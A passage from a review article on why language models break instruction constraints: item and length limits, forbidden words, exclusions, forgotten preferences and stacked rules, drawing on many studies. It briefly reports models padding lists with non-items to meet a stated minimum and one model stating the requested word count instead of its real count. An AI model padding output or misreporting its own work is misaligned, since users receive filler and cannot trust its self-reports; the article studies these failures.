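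To find out why models missed the target, the researchers asked them to end each answer by stating how many words it contained. In the examples they present, models wrote too much when the target was short and reported fewer words than they had written. When the target was long, they wrote too little and reported more words than they had written. A model that stopped when its own estimate reached the target would make these errors, so miscounting may partly explain what looks like bad planning. But the reported counts are not always real estimates. According to *LIFEBench* (2025), the fuller version of the paper, GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when it had written a different number of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft, which helped somewhat with short lengths but not with long ones.

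A model that gets better at counting words does not necessarily get better at stopping at the right length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) taught four small models to say how many words a text contained. This training alone moved Qwen2.5-3B's score on LIFEBench from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded answers of the right length. Models that had first learned to count finished 3.93 points higher on average than models given only the reinforcement learning. Learning to count therefore helped, but the models also had to learn to use that ability while writing, which fits what Hou and colleagues inferred about Llama.

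### Treating the number as a target

The best evidence that models aim for a particular number of items comes from tests on documents that contain fewer items than the prompt requires. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job adverts, and asked them to list all the items of one kind, such as the requests in an email. The prompt included a schema, a formal description of the JSON output that can set a minimum number of entries. The main comparison used documents with fewer true items than the minimum, which was three or five.

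When the prompt gave no number, 34.5% of the lists were longer than the true count, compared with 55.4% when the schema included a minimum, even though no software enforced it. For example, one email contained a single request, but the schema set a minimum of three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

Prompts that asked for "up to k" items raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though a maximum, unlike a minimum, gives the model no reason to add entries. Stating a maximum in the schema barely changed that share. Miscounting is an unlikely explanation, because a minimum of five produced longer lists than a minimum of three for the same documents, and a minimum had no effect when the document already held enough items. The models seem to have added items to reach the number they were given, though the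 two smallest models showed no clear increase.

By the same logic, a user who asks for "at most five restaurants" in a village with three suitable ones may get five. A program that counts bullets would pass that answer, even though two of the entries are padding. Barali and Paudel added an instruction to list all the available items if there were fewer than the minimum. On average, this removed the lengthening, but the models then missed more of the true items.

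### How training comes to favour longer answers

The preference for length starts with human ratings. People who compare two answers often choose the longer one, sometimes with good reason, since it may cover more. Researchers studied the effects of this in 2023 and 2024. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that Singhal and colleagues found longer answers over-represented among those that raters chose. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward length itself. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work by Shen and colleagues, who found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not make them more helpful. Eisenstein and colleagues then showed that reinforcement learning could turn a slight bias toward length in the ratings into a large one in the assistant.

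A small example with invented numbers shows how this could defeat an item limit. Suppose a user asks for exactly five ideas, and the reward model has learned to add 0.3 for each useful idea and to subtract 0.4 for a broken limit. The scores are:

- five ideas: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5
- seven ideas: 7 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.7

The longer answer scores 0.2 higher. The reward model's training formula predicts from this gap that a rater would prefer the longer answer with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%, which is a weak preference. Reinforcement learning magnifies it. A common method maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the model wrote five and seven ideas equally often before training and β is 0.1, the odds of seven over five become e², or about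 7.4 to 1, so the model writes seven ideas 88% of the time. If the reward model had subtracted more than 0.6 for breaking the limit, training would have favoured five.

More recent measurements show that the bias persists but is no longer universal. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and model judges preferred verbose answers 60.1% of the time and structured answers 89.5% of the time, and the researchers traced such biases to the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates length by using school mathematics problems, whose correct answers can be short or long. An older reward model scored the wordier solutions higher, whereas some of the newest ones overcorrected and penalised them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests model judges by comparing answers with padded versions of themselves. Llama clearly preferred the padded versions (+0.44, where zero is neutral),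 while Claude slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). Both usually recognised when an answer had been cut short, so Claude's result doesn't reflect a preference for shorter answers regardless of content.

Rubrics can create the same pressure without a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) studied training that rewards answers for meeting a rubric. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. Criteria that require something to be absent showed no such relationship with length. A limit of five items is a criterion of this second kind, because a model meets it by not writing a sixth. A rubric made mostly of things to include will therefore do little to keep a model within that limit.

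Length bias is also hard to remove without making the reward model less accurate, because extra length sometimes improves an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also reduced the reward model's overall agreement with raters and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

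None of these studies measured whether models follow an item limit. A preference for length may explain why a model returns seven ideas instead of five, especially since a model is unlikely to miscount such a short list. It can't explain lists that are too short, or why models wrote far too little when given LIFEBench's requests for long texts.

### The pull of a pattern already in the text

Earlier text in a conversation can also work against a limit, because a model trained to predict text tends to continue the patterns in it. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests such patterns against explicit instructions. In one test, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant answers "EU", and ask a new question to see which answer the model gives.

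One study tested 13 models on 16 instructions. When the required answer was a fixed phrase, average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four models had dropped to 50% or less after a single exchange that contradicted the instruction. General ability did not predict which models would keep giving the fixed answers.

Models resisted the pattern better when their answers varied. They followed instructions to translate, write code or adopt a persona 43% of the time on average, compared with 27% for instructions to give a fixed answer. Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests on three models to find out why. In one, models had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word answers. They fell into the pattern about as easily as with fixed answers. In the other, they had to write varied sentences on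 a set topic unrelated to the questions, and they resisted the pattern much better. Repetitive output therefore seems to matter more than how much attention the task demands.

Reasoning before answering helped, raising GPT-5.2's compliance from 17% to 64% with fixed answers and from 57% to 92% with varied ones. But Hermes-4 70B sometimes reasoned correctly about the conflict and still gave the answer that fit the pattern. The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. With fixed answers, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the instruction agreed with its trained values or with the facts, and 6% when it went against them. If a learned preference for long answers works in a similar way, a tight item limit may be among the instructions that models stop following early.

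Suppose a user asks for five items at the start of a conversation, and the assistant then replies with several lists of eight. Each of those lists makes the next one more likely to have eight items too. Correcting the assistant does not remove this pattern, but starting a new conversation would.

It is less clear that the same thing happens within a single list, which the study did not test. Five bullets with the same layout form a pattern that a sixth would continue. But the items usually differ, which should weaken the effect, and training data contains a great many lists that end. If the effect is real, it should cause models to write too many items more often than too few, and it should be strongest in long lists of brief, similar entries such as keywords or names.

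## Why do models mention what they were told to leave out?

An exclusion applies at every point in the answer, and a single slip breaks it. Unlike an item limit, it doesn't require the model to track how much it has written. How often a model slips should depend on how strongly the request calls for the excluded thing. When a user asks for the capital of France and bans the word "Paris", nearly everything the model has learned about the question points to that word. A ban on one restaurant should be easier to follow when the user asks for restaurants in a large city, because the model has plenty of others to name.

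A popular explanation is that the instruction itself causes the mention, an effect researchers call priming. A user who writes "leave out Luigi's" puts the name in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to mention it, just as people told "don't think of a pink elephant" tend to think of one.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested both ideas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one word as its natural completion. Some were idioms with a gap ("Spill the ___"), some asked for facts or common knowledge, and some were surreal sentences whose missing word was less certain. Each prompt had a plain form that asked for a one-word answer and a second form that also forbade the expected word, with a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'beans' in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt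 in the second form, 40,000 in all, and counted how often the forbidden word appeared.

Semantic pressure, written P₀, is the probability that the model would produce the word if nobody had forbidden it. Since a model can write the same word in several ways, P₀ adds up their probabilities:

P₀ = P("Paris") + P("paris") + P("Paris.") + …

If a spelling takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose that, without a ban, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Paris." 0.06 and "PARIS" 0.01. The semantic pressure is their sum, 0.87.

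Rana fitted a curve that predicts p, the probability of a violation once the ban is in place:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀),

where σ is again the logistic function. For P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is about 39%. The model actually broke the ban 5% of the time at low pressure and 44% of the time at high pressure, so the curve is slightly too flat.

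These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version reported 9% and 46%, so the revision did not change the main finding. The first version also reported violation rates of 20%, 20% and 21% for three ranges of pressure in between. In that data, the violation rate stayed level across the middle ranges and more than doubled once P₀ passed 0.8, rather than climbing steadily with pressure. However, only 391 of the 2,500 prompts fell in the middle ranges.

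Pressure may not be the only reason for that jump. A prompt with very high pressure usually has a single right answer, so the model can't both answer correctly and obey the ban. If "Paris" is the banned answer, any other single word is wrong, but Rana's checking program accepts it. Some of the violations may therefore occur because the model favors a correct answer over the ban, which is a different problem from failing to suppress a word.

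### The last layers of the model

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer updates an internal state, and the final state determines the probability of each possible next token. Rana used the logit lens, which converts the state after any layer into token probabilities as if the computation had stopped there. Through most of the layers, the expected word had almost no probability, whether or not the prompt banned it. Its probability rose only near the end, from about layer 22 to layer 27.

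The first version of the paper, which Rana later corrected in part, gives these average probabilities for the expected word after the last layer:

| Outcome under the ban | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| The model broke the ban | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The ban lowered the word's average probability by about 23 percentage points when the model obeyed and about 5 points when it failed. Since the word became less likely on average even in the failures, the model did not just ignore the instruction. The difference between the two groups is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures, because the model produces a forbidden word mostly when the word has stayed likely. Any set of failures will therefore show weak suppression, whatever the reason for it.

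Rana then compared the two main parts of each layer, the attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes the state at each token separately. At layer 27, according to the first version, attention lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.05 in the successes and 0.13 in the failures. The feed-forward network raised it by 0.10 in the successes and 0.39 in the failures. Attention therefore lowered the probability more in the failures, but the feed-forward network raised it by even more. This would make sense if feed-forward networks store associations such as the one between "capital of France" and "Paris", as earlier research suggests.

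To test for causes, Rana used activation patching on 769 high-pressure prompts, which involves copying the internal state at one layer from the run without the ban into the run with it and measuring the change in the banned word's probability. In the first version, copying at layers 24 to 27 raised the probability by up to 0.07, while copying at layers 0 to 22 lowered it. Rana concluded that the last layers drive the violations.

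The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The state after the last layer almost completely determines the output, so replacing it with the state from the run without the ban should restore the unrestricted answer regardless of what caused the violation. The result for the early layers is also puzzling, because a state from a prompt without a ban made the forbidden word less likely. Perhaps a state copied from a different prompt disrupts the computation. Rana acknowledges that replacing whole states is a coarse method, and that all the experiments used one model and one-word answers.

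### How much does naming the word matter?

The two versions of the paper differ most on priming. In the first version, Rana attributed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to priming and advised users not to name the forbidden word. A failure counted as priming if the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not", or if the instruction raised the word's probability.

The first of these criteria can't separate failures from successes, because the typical success meets it too. At high pressure, the forbidden word received an average attention share of 0.205 in the failures and 0.200 in the successes, while "do not" received 0.141 and 0.142.

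The revised version uses a rise in the forbidden word's probability as evidence of priming. The instruction made the word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, so priming does occur. But it can't explain the other 73% of the failures, where the instruction did not raise the word's probability. It probably doesn't fully explain the 27% either, since the model sometimes obeyed after the same kind of rise.

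In the first version, Rana suggested replacements for the direct ban, such as "Do not mention any cities" or a clue about what the word rhymes with, but did not test them. They might avoid priming in a minority of cases, but they would also remove the name that the model needs to know exactly what to suppress. The keyword test by Zhan and colleagues also suggests that naming a word helps models suppress it, since putting a word next to "avoid" often made models drop it even when they were supposed to use it.

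### Forbidden words in the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using any of the related words on a list. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play the game with 194 cards from the Italian edition. The prompt gave the target word and the forbidden words, and asked for a description of at most 30 words. It also banned any word with the same root as a forbidden one. For comparison, the models also described the same targets from a prompt that didn't mention the ban.

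The table shows how many descriptions contained a forbidden word, and how many contained only a related word with the same root:

| Model | Forbidden word, no ban | Forbidden word, with ban | Related word only, no ban | Related word only, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |

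Gemma produced valid descriptions for 91.2% of the cards, where a description also failed if it gave away the target. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did so for 72.2% without reasoning and 97.4% with it. The lists made the forbidden words far less common, which is evidence against the idea that naming a word mainly primes a model to use it.

The study also tested Gemma with prompts that named only the target, not the forbidden words. For each forbidden word, the researchers looked for a matching feature in the model's internal state and steered the model away from it. Forbidden words still appeared in 31.4% of the descriptions, compared with 2.6% when the prompt listed them. The steering method may be weak, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that leaving the forbidden words out of the prompt is safer. The researchers also tried blocking the model from outputting the forbidden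 tokens during decoding.

These small models did much better than Qwen because their task allowed more correct answers. Rana's model had to give one word, and the ban removed the best one. In Taboo, the model can use up to 30 words and describe the target in many ways, so it can always find another correct description.

The pressure on each word was also lower. About 52% of Gemma's unrestricted descriptions contained at least one forbidden word. If a card's five words were equally likely and independent of one another, each would have a pressure of about 0.14. At that pressure, Rana's curve predicts a violation rate of 7% per word, or about 31% for a description with five forbidden words, but the actual rate was 2.6%. This rough calculation suggests that lower pressure alone can't explain the difference, and that a curve fitted to one-word answers from Qwen shouldn't be applied to other tasks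 and models.

Differences in how the researchers picked tokens probably also contributed. Rana drew answers at random according to their probabilities, whereas Candussio and colleagues always took the most probable token. Suppose a ban lowers a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.3 and another word becomes more probable. Random drawing would still produce the forbidden word about 30% of the time, but always taking the most probable token would never produce it.

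Reasoning also helps, because a model can draft a description, compare it with the list and try again before answering. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's use of forbidden words fell from 16.0% to 1.0%. Some of that improvement may come from a repetition penalty, which the researchers used only with reasoning. The penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. In common software, this includes tokens in the prompt, which contained the forbidden words.

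People show a similar pattern. When the researchers asked volunteers to describe cards without preparation, 7 of 39 descriptions broke the strict rule, nearly always by using a related word. When volunteers had time to think, only one description in 40 did.

### Excluding a meaning

In the game Taboo, the model can check its draft against a list of forbidden words. When a user asks for only the economic causes of Rome's fall, the model has no such list, because the request rules out every military or political explanation, however it is worded.

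Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, tested such requests with 1,024 questions based on textbooks of physics, biology and history. Each question asks for an explanation from one perspective. From the textbooks, a language model had extracted the valid lines of explanation for each question. On average, about two belonged to the requested perspective and three did not. A model judge then decided which of them an answer contained. Let A be the set it found and T the set that fits the request. The scores are

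precision = |A ∩ T| / |A| and recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|.

Suppose the textbook supports two economic explanations and three others. An answer that gives both economic explanations and two military ones has a recall of 100%, because it includes everything the user wanted, but a precision of 50%, because half of what it includes should have been left out.

In the most favourable setting, the models received only facts that supported the requested perspective. Kim and Kim then added an instruction to exclude information and entities from other perspectives:

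| Model | Precision without the exclusion | Precision with the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.2% | 45.4% |

An answer that included every line of explanation would score 41.4%, so the models were only a little more selective. Unlike in Taboo, reasoning did not help. In a separate comparison without the explicit exclusion, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its precision from 48.5% to 43.7%. Kim and Kim suggest, but did not test, that training has taught models to prefer comprehensive answers, the same preference that can push a list over its limit.

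The instruction was also much vaguer than most users' exclusions. It did not name the perspectives to leave out, and the question only hinted at the one to keep. The rules for generating the questions forbade direct synonyms of the relationship between the topics. A typical question was how the Balkan crisis "serves as a specific illustration of broader trends". Kim and Kim argue that the models must have understood what was wanted, since they had received only the relevant facts. But those facts may not be enough for a model to identify which ways of connecting them are off limits.

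Some of the perspectives are also hard to separate. In one example, a model was asked for a political explanation of a link between American imperialism and mobilisation for the First World War. Its answer lost marks partly for saying which came first, although it is hard to explain how one event led to another without implying their order. The researchers rescored four models on questions where three annotators agreed that the unwanted explanations were valid and distinct. Precision did not noticeably rise, so ambiguous questions are a less likely cause. The rescoring does not show that a good answer could give one explanation without implying another, and the study has no scores from human experts to settle this. The results show that models blend explanations, but do not show that they would ignore a plain request to leave out the military causes.

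Exclusions can also concern a property of the items, as when a car buyer rules out automatics. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) took 149 requests from a car-buying forum that specified a transmission or a drivetrain (which wheels the engine drives), and collected three answers to each from seven models. They checked whether the recommended cars met these requirements using official records and manufacturers' specifications.

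Of the 3,129 answers, 34 clearly conflicted with the request, 356 clearly satisfied it, and 2,739 could not be classified, mostly because the answer did not identify a specific enough version of the car or the records were inconclusive. Half of the clear conflicts came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8. In a similar check of 924 headphone recommendations against requirements such as "wireless", 795 complied, 129 could not be resolved, and none conflicted.

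These results look much better than the perspective scores, but they don't establish the true violation rate. The 34 conflicts are 1.1% of all the car answers and 8.7% of those that could be settled, but so many answers remain unresolved that neither figure is a fair estimate. The audit also combines positive requirements ("must be a manual") with exclusions ("no automatics"), so it can't show whether models handle exclusions worse. A model may also violate a property exclusion because it has wrong or missing facts about a car's transmission or a restaurant's menu, rather than because it disregarded the instruction.

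### Exclusions stated earlier in a conversation

Users often mention a dislike once and expect the model to remember it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether models do this with a benchmark called PrefEval. In one example, a user tells the chatbot "I don't like jazz" and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where jazz is a main attraction. The benchmark contains 1,000 such pairs of preference and question, with each preference expressed in three forms, from direct statements to hints. The researchers chose questions for which an ordinary answer would probably conflict with the preference, and they inserted unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

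After ten turns of conversation, or about 3,000 tokens, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. The researchers then tried adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider what the user had said earlier. These are the results for questions about restaurants while travelling:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
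| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Gemini went from 7% to 91% with the reminder, so after ten turns it could still find the preference but did not apply it unprompted. After 300 turns the reminder helped only o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the other two had probably lost track of the preference. Reminders also led to a different error, in which a model correctly acknowledged the preference and then recommended something that violated it.

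PrefEval is a harsh test of exclusions because a statement like "I don't like jazz" is not an instruction. A model that suggests a jazz club may have failed to infer what the user wanted rather than disobeyed a request. The models tested are also from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models perform.

Newer models still have trouble with preferences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the invented histories of 100 users. Performance dropped as the histories grew longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly. The study also found that in multiple-choice tests of dislikes, a model can pick out the right option without knowing anything about the user, because the three wrong options all contain the disliked thing. When the models instead judged whether a single option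 was suitable, their scores were typically lower and closer to chance.

Explicit rules can last longer. Canaverde and colleagues gave models one constraint at the start of a conversation and checked every answer for 50 turns. Accuracy fell steadily, but the best-performing model lost no more than 12% and was still fairly accurate at the end. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its original level. This suggests that the age of an instruction matters more than the length of the conversation, and that users can recover some compliance by repeating an exclusion.

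Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, asked whether models that break a standing rule have forgotten it. They tested seven recent models at five points between the third and twelfth turns of a conversation. At each point they made two copies of the conversation, one in which the user asked the next question and one in which the user asked the model to restate the rule. An answer counted as a success only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. Success rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and barely declined on average between the third turn and the twelfth.

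In about 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still restate the rule. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures. Without Gemini, the share was 84.4%, but that is 27 of only 32 failures. The rules covered numbers, formats, roles, facts and conditional logic, with no separate category for exclusions. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, although two other judges largely agreed with its verdicts on a sample.

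The finding has some support elsewhere. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes DriftBench, a benchmark by Kruthof that measures how often models accurately restate constraints while violating them. The paper also addresses the opposite error, in which a model keeps following a requirement after the user has withdrawn it. For example, a model might keep leaving out a restaurant that the user banned and later allowed again.

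If a model can repeat a rule it has just broken, a reply confirming that the model remembers an exclusion is poor evidence that its next answer will comply. A larger memory won't solve this problem by itself, because where reminders helped in PrefEval, they prompted the model to use information it could already find.

### Habits from training

Semantic pressure usually comes from the subject, as when a question about France makes a model likely to say "Paris". Training can also give a model a habit that appears regardless of the subject, and a ban on that habit has to overcome it in every sentence.

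ChatGPT's best-known habit was using the em dash, the long dash that many readers came to treat as a sign of machine-written text. Users could forbid it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations, but ChatGPT kept using it. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that the chatbot would now follow that instruction. The report includes no compliance figures and no explanation of what OpenAI changed.

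A comma or a full stop can easily replace an em dash, so ChatGPT had alternatives. The difficulty may be that every sentence is another opportunity to use one. Suppose an instruction lowers the chance of an em dash to 2% per sentence, and treat the sentences as independent. The probability of at least one in a text of 50 sentences is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A user would see the instruction fail in most long answers, even if it had removed nearly all the dashes.

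OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models started using goblins and other creatures as metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

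The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used during reinforcement learning to favour playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The reward applied only when the prompt requested the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI believes the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as training data. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, and training on them made the next model more likely to mention goblins too. That model's answers could then also become training data.

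In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, and these changes to training should reduce the tendency to use those words. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it showed the habit even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the developer prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

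OpenAI also published a command for users who want the model to mention goblins again. It deletes every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins", so the instruction meant to suppress the word evidently includes it. OpenAI does not report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without that line, a comparison that would have tested priming in a widely used product.

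## Why does reliability fall when several constraints apply at once?

People often stack constraints, as in the restaurant request, and a developer's standing instructions may contain dozens of rules. An answer to such a request can easily fail on joint compliance even if the model is good at following each rule. If the probabilities of meeting the k constraints are p₁ to p_k, and failures are independent, then

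P(all k met) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k.

For ten constraints with a probability of 95% each, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% each it is about 90%.

Independence means that breaking one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaking another. If all the failures occurred in the same answers, 95% of answers would comply fully. If no answer contained more than one failure, only 50% would. The share of fully compliant answers can fall below 50% only if the rates for individual constraints also fall, which could happen if adding constraints makes each one harder to meet.

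### From one constraint to twelve

The most detailed measurements come from the Constraint Saturation Evaluation in Mariya Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Vasileva gave 15 models requests with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. One request calls for a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software shuffled the order of the constraints and rejected combinations that no text could satisfy. Programs made all 369,753 checks. The compliance figures exclude 55,645 of them, which concerned deliberately impossible requests.

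Across all the models, per-constraint compliance with k constraints was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

so each added constraint reduced the rate to 92.2% of what it had been. Vasileva fitted this formula to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, per-constraint compliance was about 41% and joint compliance was 5.7%. At twelve, joint compliance was 1.4%.

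The models differed widely. The table shows per-constraint compliance for five of them, and the number of constraints at which each one's joint compliance first fell below 50%:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint compliance below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 constraints |
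| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 constraints |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 constraints |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 constraints |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Models can probably handle more constraints than this in everyday requests, because many of the constraints tested were unusually hard. One required the word counts of successive sentences to form a palindrome. If a model met each of eight easier constraints 98% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would meet all eight in about 85% of its answers.

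Token limits and refusals, which have little to do with keeping track of constraints, also explain some of the decline. Most models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, and those that reasoned at length sometimes ran out before they finished. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed requests that could be met, about half of the failures were refusals, whereas the Llama models almost never refused.

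### Why joint compliance is higher than the average suggests

Multiplying the average compliance rate by itself greatly underestimates how often all the constraints are met at once. For eight constraints, the estimate is 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%, roughly a seventieth of the 5.7% that Vasileva measured.

One reason is that the average combines very different models. Suppose one model meets each of eight constraints 80% of the time and another only 20%. Their average is 50%, which would predict that 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of answers meet all eight. But the better model meets all eight in 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its answers and the other almost never does, so the rate across both is about 8%. Repeating this calculation with the actual rates of all 15 models gives about 1.5%.

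Most of the remaining gap probably comes from failures that occur in the same answers. A refusal or an unfinished answer breaks many constraints at once. DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro also often omitted the tags meant to mark the final answer, so the programs checked their reasoning as well. Over all the possible requests, DeepSeek's per-constraint and joint compliance were both 22.4%, so it nearly always met every constraint or none. Differences in difficulty between constraints can add to the effect if easy ones tend to appear together. The filter for impossible combinations may have caused some of this grouping, since it rejected about 82% of the combinations of eight.

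Vasileva also measured whether particular constraints tended to fail together, using the φ coefficient. This is a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. Across 601 pairs the average was 0.067, and only one pair was below −0.05. The highest values were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic had a φ of 0.50. The acrostic needs one sentence for each letter of a word, so a wrong number of sentences breaks both constraints.

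Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. This is more accurate for pairs of constraints than for whole answers, at least for GPT-5.5, the strongest model. Given six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of answers, but it did so in at least 50%. Six constraints form 15 pairs, so even weak correlations can add up.

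### Counts suffer more than forbidden words

The constraints did not all become harder at the same rate. These are the results for six of them, averaged over the models. The last column gives the loss per added constraint as a share of the constraint's initial rate:

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all requests | Loss per added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | 1.1% |
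| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | 3.5% |
| Exactly N bullet points | 99% | 67% | 4.5% |
| Exactly N sentences | 100% | 54% | 6.0% |
| Never repeat a word | 47% | 28% | 8.5% |

With eight or more constraints, models still avoided the forbidden word 87.4% of the time. Vasileva attributes the pattern to how much a model has to track as it writes, which is little for a forbidden word and a lot for an exact sentence count. Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, so a 48-word text scored about 0.96 when the target was 50. Constraints with a partial-credit score much higher than their pass rate tended to degrade faster. The difference suggests that models interpreted the instructions correctly but could not keep following them.

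The explanation doesn't fit every case. Avoiding a letter requires attention to every word, yet models managed it 47% of the time when it was the only constraint and 45% of the time with seven or more others. Excluding refusals and remarks about the rule, most failures had the forbidden letter in the first fifth of the answer.

Item limits are a partial exception too. A model that wrote six bullets instead of five should have received most of the credit, but the partial score for bullet points was only three percentage points above the pass rate, so few failures were near misses. The failures were more likely answers with no usable list, for example because the model refused or used another format. This fits the evidence that current models can count short lists, but it also means they can fail to meet a short item limit for reasons unrelated to counting.

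Models avoided forbidden words 98% of the time when there were no other constraints. This is encouraging for exclusions, but it probably applies only to words that the context doesn't strongly call for. Qwen avoided an expected one-word answer much less often.

Exclusions also held up when the task became harder. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal that combined constraints on form with tasks ranging from simple questions to chains of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%. It fell by up to 50% for constraints that applied at the end of the answer, but hardly changed for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% to 100%.

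### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. The first was to have the model plan before writing. For comparison, the models also answered without planning but with the same token allowance. Planning made no consistent difference, even though two of the three models followed the planning instruction every time. The strongest model did slightly worse with planning. The larger token allowance alone raised DeepSeek's threshold from three constraints to five.

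DeepSeek, the weakest of the three models, improved the most when asked to check and revise its answer. Its joint compliance rose by 11.5 points, compared with 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and no change for Claude Opus 4.7.

The remaining remedy was to generate five answers and count the request as a success if any of them met every constraint. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be

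1 − (1 − p)^N.

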